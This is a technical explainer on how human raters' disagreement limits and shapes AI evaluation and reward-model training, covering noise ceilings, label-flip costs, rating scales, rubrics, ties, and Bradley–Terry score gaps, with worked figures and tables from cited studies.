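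1. Define the perfect predictor as the average rating that each item would get if similar people rated it again and again. The remaining noise averages out to zero for every item, so the predictor's covariance with the observed averages equals its own variance. Its correlation with them is therefore the square root of its variance divided by theirs.
2. Calculate V, the variance of the observed averages, directly from the data.
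3. Estimate the noise in each observed average. If an item has m ratings with a variance of s², the noise variance is s²/m. Let E be the mean of this quantity over all items.
4. By the law of total variance, V is the perfect predictor's variance plus E, so subtract E from V to find the variance that the predictor could explain.

The result is

ρ-Perfect = √((V − E) / V)

Suppose V is 1 and each item has four ratings. On half the items raters mostly agree (s² = 0.2), and on the other half they disagree (s² = 1.6). The noise is 0.05 for the easy items and 0.40 for the divisive ones, so E is 0.225 and the ceiling is √0.775, or 0.88. Doubling the number of ratings on the divisive items would raise the ceiling to about 0.93. Spending the same money on more ratings of the easy items would raise it only to 0.89.

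*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives the same ceiling for ratings of audio and video quality. It also shows that the expected mean squared error of any predictor can't be lower than E. This second bound is useful when the exact scores matter as well as their order.

The square of ρ-Perfect should equal the correlation between the ratings of two similar panels who rate the same items, and Cumlin tested whether it does. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he randomly split the raters of each dataset into two halves and used ρ-Perfect, computed from only one half, to predict how well the two halves would correlate. The table also includes ICC(2,k), a standard reliability measure that assumes the same number of ratings for every item.

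| Dataset | What people rated | Actual correlation | ρ-Perfect squared | ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | Speech quality | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 |
| MovieLens | Films | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 |
| SOMOS | Speech quality | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 |
| MERP | Emotional intensity of songs | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 |

ρ-Perfect was closer on all four. Its biggest advantage was on MovieLens, where films had between 5 and 583 ratings each.

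Another part of the validation is less convincing. The method assumes that the noise in the two halves is unrelated, and Cumlin supports this by reporting a covariance below 10^−18. Noisy human ratings would almost never produce a covariance that close to zero, so the figure probably reflects how Cumlin calculated it rather than how the raters behaved. Splitting one panel also can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

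Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, which rules out datasets with a single label per item. The ratings also have to be unfiltered. HelpSteer2's team kept the three scores that agreed most, so the remaining spread is too small and would give too high a ceiling on model scores. Even a correct ceiling applies to the population, so a model can score slightly above it on a limited sample by luck, as Wan and colleagues note.

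### The ceiling for a choice between two responses

For paired choices, developers usually report accuracy, meaning how often a model picks the same response as an annotator. The rate at which annotators agree with one another limits the best possible accuracy to a range.

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair, so p is at least one half. The best prediction is the popular response, which matches a random annotator with probability p. Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If m = 2p − 1 is the popular response's lead, these become

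best accuracy on the pair = (1 + m) / 2

agreement on the pair = (1 + m²) / 2

If annotators agree on a share a of all pairs, the average of m² must be 2a − 1. The best accuracy depends on the average of m instead. Because m is always between 0 and 1, its average is at least as large as the average of m², and no larger than the square root of that average. Therefore

a ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

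Agreement of 73%, which is near the low end of the range for InstructGPT's contractors, can come from very different datasets, with ceilings from 73% to 84%. The ceiling is 73% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, where nobody can do better than chance. It is 84% if annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, so that each pair has a clear favourite.

Collecting several labels per pair helps to show which case applies, but can leave the answer uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimated the unavoidable error for GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For one version of the labels, its figures imply an unavoidable error of about 15% under a conservative estimator and about 38% under another. The most accurate model tested had an error of 38%, so it had either reached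 the limit on accuracy or could still avoid more than half of its mistakes, depending on the estimator.

The two-way formula assumes that annotators are a random sample from one population, judge independently and never declare a tie. It also assumes that the model has no information about the annotator. A model with data showing that a particular person liked short answers could exceed 84%. The ceiling also rises if developers compare the model with the majority vote of several annotators, because a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's judgment.

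A model's true accuracy can exceed this ceiling. If annotators make factual mistakes on 16% of pairs, a model that is always correct will score only 84% against them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proved that the annotators' own accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, as long as one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For a large group that agrees 73% of the time, this gives a limit of 85%. The bound of 84% is slightly tighter for two-way choices, but the square-root rule works for any number of categories.

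### What random mistakes cost in training

Suppose each pair has a right answer, and annotators record the wrong one with probability e, whichever pair they are judging. Researchers call these mistakes random flips. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains a result that goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. A model that is wrong on a share r of the pairs will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

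e + r(1 − 2e)

If two models are wrong on 20% and 30% of pairs and annotators flip 30% of the labels, the models will disagree with the labels on 38% and 42% of pairs. The better model's lead shrinks from ten percentage points to four. Random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 0.4 times as large takes about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, if annotators flip a fraction e of the labels, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

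*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) reports the same factor for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on paired choices without a separate reward model. Its bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs and e is the flip rate. To keep the bound constant as e rises, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof covers simplified models and a corrected training method that is given the flip rate, so it is better evidence of how the number of labels needed grows with e than of how many a real project needs.

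If all annotators flip binary labels independently at the same rate e, and two annotators agree on an item with probability a, then 2a − 1 equals (1 − 2e)². The number of labels needed to compensate for the flips is therefore proportional to 1/(2a − 1), which rises as agreement falls.

| Flip rate | Agreement between two annotators | Best accuracy against one annotator | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
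| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 times |
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 73% | 84% | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 70% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 52% | 60% | 25 times |

A flip rate of 30% has the same effect as a dataset in which 40% of the labels are right and the other 60% are coin tosses. Developers need 6.25 times as many labels as with clean data because they can't tell which labels are the coin tosses. If they could delete those, they would need only 2.5 times as many.

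Flipped labels also make preferences look weaker than they are. If 90% of people prefer one response, flipping 30% of the labels reduces its apparent support to 66%, according to a formula in *ROPO* (2024). Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, saw this effect after deliberately swapping some of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference pairs, and training reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for the smaller of two models, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger one. Yet swapping 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss that the gap has shrunk.

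The harm from disagreement also depends on how hard the underlying preference is to learn. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, a flip rate of 25%, and its reward model still scored 0.757 on the RewardBench benchmark. Safety scores held up well, but scores for reasoning and difficult chat fell further. Reasoning problems often have answers that anyone can check, so objective tasks don't necessarily need fewer labels.

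The weakest part of this theory is its assumption that the flip rate is constant. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. When the flip rate varies in this way, noisy labels can favour the worse model. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of pairs, all of them easy ones that annotators never get wrong. Another is wrong on 15%, all of them hard ones where annotators flip 40% of the labels. An error on a hard pair raises the chance of disagreeing with the label only from 40% to 60%, so the second model's errors add 3 points to its disagreement with the labels, while the first model's add 10. The second model therefore looks better despite being wrong more often.

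### Why more labels can't remove a shared bias

Averaging cancels only independent errors. If each annotator adds a personal bias δ to the true quality, as in Pieper and Voran's model, the average of many ratings approaches the true quality plus the mean of δ. For annotators who tend to reward assertive wording, that mean might be half a point.

A bias like this can even make a dataset look better. Assertiveness is a property of the response, so the extra half point becomes part of τ_i and counts as signal. The reliability and the ceiling can then both approach 1, even though a model that reached the ceiling would have learned to reward assertive wording. The problem can be serious, as in *SummEval*, where the crowdworkers' averages were reliable but almost unrelated to the experts'.

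Adding annotators can make majority-vote labels less accurate. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of missing a false claim, a majority of five will miss it 68% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time.

Training methods that correct for random label flips don't fix a bias shared by a panel of annotators. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) swapped labels according to the length of the responses, so that the data favoured shorter ones. Once the flip rate reached 20%, a method that models label noise did worse than ordinary direct preference optimization, which makes no correction. To find a shared bias, developers need evidence from outside the panel, such as a careful fact check or a different group of annotators.

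### What disappears with the divided items

Many developers delete the items that raters disagree on, as HelpSteer2 did. There is a reasonable case for this, because when people are evenly split over a pair of responses, a single label is effectively random and adds noise to training.

Developers can't reliably identify the pairs that people disagree on from only a few labels per pair. Suppose they collect three labels for each pair and keep only the unanimous pairs. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, developers will keep it 37% of the time, and about one in fourteen of those kept pairs will record the minority's choice. They will also discard a pair with a 90% favourite 27% of the time.

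Deleting divided pairs also changes what the dataset measures. In the earlier example with 73% agreement and a 73% ceiling, annotators were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Deleting the split pairs would raise both agreement and the ceiling to 100%, but users would still be just as divided over more than half of their requests. The dataset would no longer contain those requests, so a model could get a perfect score without being tested on them.

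Close pairs may also carry information that clear ones don't. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs changed the smaller reward model's preference in 23% of cases. Swapping the close pairs changed it in 40%, nearly as many as the 44% from swapping half of all labels at random. This suggests that reward models learn a lot from close pairs. But reversing every close label teaches a model the opposite of what people chose, which is much more harmful than deleting the pairs or recording an even split. The experiment is therefore a reason to be careful with close pairs, but it doesn't measure how much deleting them would harm the model.

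### More items or more annotators per item

With money for a fixed number of labels, developers can label many items once or fewer items several times. The variance formula favours many items when the aim is an overall average, such as a model's mean helpfulness score. With B labels in total and k per item, the variance of that average is

(kσ_τ² + σ_ε²) / B

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each item has one annotator. If the reliability of one annotator is 0.45, using three annotators per item makes the variance 1.9 times as large, because the dataset then covers only a third as many items.

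Label noise also increases the number of labels needed for training. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compared giving each item a single noisy label with taking a majority vote on fewer items. Both methods need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on clean data, where e is the probability that a label is wrong, and voting is slightly worse. This assumes that errors are random and that new items are plentiful. The second assumption is realistic when a language model can easily generate more responses.

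Repeated labels are more valuable when developers want to know how divided people are. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated ratings based on real datasets. It compared two artificial models, one deliberately made worse, and looked for the smallest number of labels that could show a statistically significant difference between them. The table gives that number for two ways of scoring the models, with the best number of raters per item in brackets. Accuracy compares a model's answer with the most common human answer, while total variation compares the whole spread of answers.

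| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| JobsQ1 (tweets, 5 categories) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| JobsQ3 (tweets, 12 categories) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two raters per item were best for accuracy except on JobsQ3, probably because a single rating doesn't reliably show the most common answer when there are twelve options. The best number for total variation was always far above ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had also found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible on a fixed budget.

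Applying these numbers literally would be a mistake. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per comment covers about eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters covers a single tweet. That may be enough to distinguish two artificial models, but not to show how well a real model handles a wide range of requests. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of a significant difference, the best number of raters for total variation on these datasets was between one and eight. They could not afford to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

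Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, concluded that the usual three to five raters are often not enough. That is fair advice for measuring the range of opinion on individual items, but it is too broad for someone who only wants to know which model does better on average.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by giving most items one label and labelling a random sample repeatedly, with at least the 50 items and three ratings each that Cumlin recommends. The single labels would cover a wide range of requests, and the sample would show how reliable they are. The sample has to be random because a ceiling estimated from items that already look controversial would not apply to the rest of the dataset.

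## What instructions, rating scales and rubrics change

Developers can average out disagreement by adding raters, and they can also try to prevent it by changing what they ask annotators to do. Clearer instructions, a different format or a checklist can raise agreement, sometimes by a lot, but they don't remove differences in what people prefer.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to handle annotators' opinions. In the prescriptive approach, developers train annotators to apply a written rule, whether or not they agree with it. A social media company needs labels of this kind if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, as in a survey, which is what a researcher needs to learn what people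 find hateful. Many projects choose neither approach, so their labels mix the rule with annotators' opinions in unknown proportions.

To compare the approaches, the team randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
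| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

An uneven split of labels doesn't explain the gap in kappa, because the figures imply chance agreement of about 67–71% in all three groups. The short definition didn't improve agreement. The posts that split raters within each group also didn't differ systematically between the control and descriptive groups, so people who get only a brief definition probably fall back on their own opinions.

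The prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78 measures how consistently annotators applied the guidelines, while the descriptive group's 0.20 measures how far annotators agreed about what is hateful. The higher agreement does not mean that the prescriptive group's views converged. Annotators were assigned at random, so all three groups probably started with a similar mix of views about hate speech, and the prescriptive group only had to set theirs aside. An annotator can record that a post doesn't meet the criteria and still find it hateful. Röttger and colleagues did not ask this group for their personal views afterwards, but there is little reason to expect that they would have agreed much more than the descriptive group.

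The same applies to helpfulness. If the guidelines required annotators to choose the shorter correct answer, they would quickly agree about the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, but the annotator who likes physics would still prefer the long one.

A rule can also produce consistent labels that few people would accept. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. They focused on agreement, and their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll conclude that for concepts like violence, researchers should rely on people's ordinary understanding instead of trying to define everything. This advice suits a survey of opinion, but it is less useful to a company that has to treat similar posts alike. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see the rule and object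 to it.

Clear instructions help most when annotators have been interpreting the same question differently without knowing it, as with HelpSteer2's early coherence ratings. They help much less with cases the guidelines don't foresee. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Guidelines also can't settle which rule is right, so people who disagree about that will disagree with whoever wrote the guidelines.

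### Paired choices and single scores

If one annotator gives two responses a 4 and a 3, and a stricter annotator gives them a 3 and a 2, they disagree on both scores but prefer the same response. Asking annotators to choose between the responses removes this kind of disagreement because strictness affects both responses equally. But when two responses are about equally good, annotators have to choose on trivial grounds, a problem that scoring each response separately avoids.

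Two recent studies found higher agreement when annotators judged outputs singly than when they compared them. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had five annotators label AI-generated videos both ways. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 when they passed or failed each video separately and 0.35 when they compared two videos. The gap in raw agreement, 77% against 55%, is misleading because the comparison evidently had more than two possible answers, which makes chance matches rarer. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, kappa between pairs of raters was 0.38 to 0.51 on a binary rating but only −0.02 to 0.23 when they chose the better response.

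These panels had five and three people, so the results may not hold more widely. InstructGPT's contractors, who ranked outputs, agreed about as well as the people who made single judgements here. A pass-or-fail judgement is also easier to make than a comparison. Two videos can both pass even though one is clearly better, and only a comparison would record the difference.

Choosing between pairwise comparison and individual scoring doesn't affect disagreement about what makes a response good. An annotator who values brevity will choose the shorter answer from a pair and also give it the higher score when scoring the answers separately.

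### How long the scale should be

Every extra point on a scale adds a boundary that annotators can place differently. For *ICLE++* (2026), two annotators scored the overall quality of essays in half-point steps. They gave the same score to 59% of the essays, differed by half a point on 36%, and by more on 5%. The annotators thought more labelled examples and a description of each half-point score would help.

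A cruder solution is to merge neighbouring points on the scale, which is worthwhile only if nobody needs the distinctions that are lost. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used five levels to describe how a language model had changed its answer. Kappa between two human readers was about 0.5 with five levels and 0.68 after these were merged into two. Agreement rose because the labels no longer distinguished, for example, an unchanged answer from a worse one.

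*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the numerical range of a scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week apart. The team measured reliability with a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

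The table shows the results for the 0-to-5 scale. Li and colleagues reported the reliability of the average rating across all twelve people. The one-person column is calculated from those figures by inverting the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Benchmark and task | Type, according to Li and colleagues | One person | Average of 12 people | Average of 6 models | People's average against models' average |
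|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B: similarity of two sentences | Objective | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| ToxiGen: toxicity | Objective | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| MoralChoice: moral decisions | Mixed | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA: truthfulness | Mixed | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| MT-Bench: general requests | Subjective | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| SummEval: summaries | Subjective | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

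The averages make people look almost equally consistent on every task, but a single rater's reliability varies widely. It is higher on the tasks that Li and colleagues call objective than on the subjective ones, though they count toxicity as objective, which is odd because it depends heavily on people's values. Single-rater reliability is lowest on truthfulness, which evidence can often settle. Li and colleagues note that many of these answers are hard to score without reference material, so the low figure may reflect difficulty more than taste.

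The paper argues for the 0-to-5 scale because people and models agreed best on it. With all the tasks pooled, the ICC between the average human and average model ratings was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The 0-to-5 scale also had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 10 was best for MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for STS-B.

The results make 0 to 5 a reasonable default, but they are weak evidence that short scales are better. If longer scales were worse, 0 to 100 should have done worst, but it almost matched 0 to 5. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so they could express 74 out of 100 as 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore did not test scales that allow only a few whole numbers, such as HelpSteer2's.

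Among the human raters, the lower ICC on the 0-to-10 scale came mainly from the six men. The ICC for the men's average rating was 0.84 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two scales, while the ICC for the six women's average was 0.92 or 0.93 on all three. In such a small group, one or two people who used the scale unusually could produce this difference.

A better scale can reduce disagreement about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, but raters with different ideas of a good summary will disagree whatever scale they use.

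### Breaking "helpful" into yes-or-no items

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of smaller ones. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each item consists of a criterion and a number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The points are negative if the criterion describes a fault. A physician or a model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is usually

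score = Σ w_j y_j / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w_j is the number of points for item j, and y_j is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

Rubrics are also common outside medicine. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), people wrote an average of 10.4 rubric items for each everyday request and 18.0 for each expert problem in science or mathematics. Each item had to be objective, cover only one thing and not overlap with the others.

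Agreement on such items depends heavily on what they ask. In *VABench* (2026), a test of spatial intelligence, three annotators applied nine yes-or-no criteria to recorded movements and were unanimous on 95.7% of nearly 30,000 items. Agreement is harder to reach on medical items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per item. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how two groups of physicians applied 30 items per case to models' answers to Chinese medical questions.

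*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparable study for overall grades. Experts from 44 occupations compared complete pieces of professional work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and spent more than an hour on average on each comparison.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement | Approximate agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VABench* | Criteria for recorded movements | 96% unanimous | 0.94 |
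| Zheng and colleagues | Specific medical items | About 77% | 0.54 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | General medical items | About 77% | 0.37 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whole pieces of work | 71% | 0.34–0.42 |

Only the *VABench* value in the last column is a published kappa. The others are rough estimates from the published agreement and the frequency of each answer. The two medical studies have nearly the same raw agreement, but chance agreement was higher for HealthBench because physicians marked 77% of its items as met, compared with about half in *ClinConsensus*. For *GDPval*, the range depends on how many comparisons were ties.

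The tasks and experts in the table differed, so it doesn't show that rubrics raise agreement. Studies that asked the same people for both kinds of judgement give mixed results. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who scored students' written answers often agreed more on the overall score than on the separate criteria. This can happen when one rater credits a good point under "evidence" and another credits it under "reasoning", which gives the same total. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, alpha for the overall similarity of two responses was 0.37. When the question was split, alpha was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning, so most of the disagreement was about meaning.

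Even a plain item can have two readings. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) includes an item requiring a guide cane for blind people to have white sections. One annotator thought this meant at least two sections, but the designer would have accepted one. Rewording can fix this kind of ambiguity.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the request was ambiguous or left out important information, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, perhaps because they could agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. Developers could therefore raise agreement a little by supplying the missing details. But real patients often leave details out, and a test without such requests would not show how models handle them.

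These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the limit on agreement is structural. They attribute 81.8% of the variation in labels to individual cases and only 2.4% to how strict each physician was. The 81.8% overstates the disagreement because it includes real differences between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't. The rate at which physicians disagreed implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation. Rewriting the criteria or screening out strict physicians would probably remove little of that disagreement.

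### From the items to their weights

People can agree on every item and still disagree about which response is better. Suppose both explanations of Schrödinger's cat say that the cat seems to be alive and dead at once. Only the brief one takes fewer than four sentences, and only the long one explains why Schrödinger invented the story. The two annotators agree on all of this but give the items different weights:

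| Item | Brief response | Long response | First annotator's weight | Second annotator's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the cat seems alive and dead at once | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Takes fewer than four sentences | Yes | No | 4 | 1 |
| Explains why Schrödinger invented the story | No | Yes | 1 | 4 |

The brief response wins by 9 points to 6 with the first annotator's weights, and the long one wins by 9 to 6 with the second's. The annotators agree on every item, but their original dispute about how much a reader wants to know has become a dispute about two weights. Leaving out either of the last two items would settle it as arbitrarily as choosing the weights would.

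Equal weights don't avoid the problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor style items can together outweigh factual correctness, and that overlapping items count the same quality more than once. In one of its examples, a response that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours scores lower than a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

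The choice of weights in a rubric can strongly affect the result. The rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing, gives 50 of its 100 points to expression, 40 to content and 10 to organisation. A panel had changed the weights of an existing framework and added two criteria for creativity. Another panel could easily have given content the most points.

Experts tend to approve of one another's rubric items. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning with item weights from −10 to 10, a second expert reviewed each rubric, and agreement on the items' validity was 93.9%. But approving a list is much easier than independently writing the same one. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the *ClinConsensus* cases, the answers met only 34% of the items, perhaps partly because some physicians wrote briefly. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge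 that their equal weights ignore how dangerous different errors are.

A good rubric therefore works like a prescriptive guideline. It can make annotators consistent and show outsiders which qualities raise the score, but people who want different things from a response will want different rubrics.

### Ties and "no opinion"

Suppose four annotators think two responses are equally good. If they have to pick one, each is in effect tossing a coin, and all four will agree only one time in eight. If they can choose "tie", they can agree every time. Allowing ties removes the disagreement that the forced choice created, but not all disagreement. MultiPref's annotators could declare a tie, and they still often favoured different responses.

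A tie option also adds a source of disagreement. Two annotators may both slightly prefer the same response, but one calls it the winner and the other calls the pair a tie. Lian and colleagues note that it is hard to set a standard for how small a difference should count as a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues reduced the effect on their agreement figure by counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. This half credit raises the level of agreement expected by chance. If wins and losses are equally common and a share t of the answers are ties, chance agreement is (1 + t²)/2, which is 50% without ties and about 56% if a third of the answers are ties.

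A tie can mean that both responses are excellent or that both are terrible. When Lian and colleagues trained their reward model, they treated two passing videos as equal but not two failing ones, because one failure may be much worse than another.

An annotator who chooses "no opinion" is declining to judge, which is different from calling a tie. This option could help with the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, because a missing label is better than an invented one. But it is also the quickest way past a difficult item, so annotators who would have formed a view with more effort may choose it too.

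A "no opinion" option also changes whose views the labels represent. Suppose three of ten annotators firmly prefer response A, one firmly prefers B, and six have no preference. If all ten have to choose and the six pick at random, A will win by about 6 to 4. If the six can answer "no opinion", A wins by 3 to 1, which looks like a much stronger preference. Developers should therefore publish the number of people who declined to answer. The option doesn't remove the disagreement between the three annotators who prefer A and the one who prefers B.

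## What reward models and automatic judges do with divided labels

When annotators disagree about two responses, a reward model still has to give each one a score. The Bradley–Terry rule converts the gap between the scores into a predicted share of people who prefer one response, so in principle the scores can represent how divided annotators are. But developers often discard that information before training, and both reward models and automatic judges pick one response as better even when people disagree.

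### What a 60–40 split becomes

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, and let g be the score gap r_A − r_B. Training minimises the average penalty

L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

The slope of this penalty is σ(g) − p, which is zero when the predicted share equals the actual share. The gap therefore settles at

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 0 when annotators split evenly, ln 1.5 (about 0.41) when 60% prefer A, and about 2.20 when 90% do.

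This holds when every annotator's label is a separate training example, but many developers take a majority vote first. If three annotators each have a 60% chance of preferring A, then A wins the vote with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648. The gap becomes ln(0.648 / 0.352), or about 0.61. With 25 annotators, A wins about 85% of votes and the gap is about 1.70. A larger panel identifies the majority's choice more reliably, but it also makes annotators look closer to unanimous. Votes of 2–1 and 3–0 produce the same label, so the reward model's training data doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

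These values apply when the training data contain many similar pairs. If a pair is unlike any other and has a single label, a large model can keep widening the gap.

Even an accurate reward gap between A and B can produce a one-sided language model. Reinforcement learning usually rewards high scores but penalizes moving away from the starting model, with the penalty weighted by β. When training balances the two optimally, it multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(g/β), where g is the reward gap. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to produce either response and β is 0.1, a common value. A gap of 0.41 then multiplies the odds by about 58, so the trained model gives A 98% of the time. A gap of 0.61 raises this to 99.8%. With the gap of 0.41, the model would reproduce the 60–40 split only if β were 1.

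### Why a small gap is ambiguous

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller score gaps to pairs of responses that people disagree on. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some models were trained on one combined label per pair and others on every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, combining the labels made the model more confident, as the arithmetic predicts. The average predicted support for the higher-scoring response was 79% with combined labels and 67% with individual ones.

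The main test was whether a small gap could identify pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table also shows how accurately each model predicted annotators' choices.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
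|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Predicted score, combined labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Predicted score, all labels | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
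| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Every model trained to give a single score was slightly below chance, at 0.44 to 0.49. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40. Training on all the labels didn't help, even though it should bring the gap in scores closer to the real split among raters.

A likely reason is that Bradley–Terry gives the same near-zero gap whether annotators find the two responses equally good or half strongly prefer one and half the other. Strongly divided pairs also tend to contain very different responses, which give a reward model more features to tell them apart than two near-copies would.

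One of the score-predicting models scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when their preferences diverged. The last figure is about halfway between the other two, so Zhang and colleagues somewhat overstate the similarity when they describe the gaps on diverging pairs as akin to those on agreed ones. But the gap rose to 1.34 for the most strongly divided pairs, where a model that allowed for disagreement would produce a smaller one.

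### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to predict how much people's scores will vary. In a mean-variance reward model, each response gets an average score μ and a variance σ², and the score that a random annotator would give follows a normal distribution. The difference between two responses is then also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses alike. Zhang and colleagues estimated it during training from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They counted a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, with matching negative cut-offs for B. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of these labels match what annotators chose.

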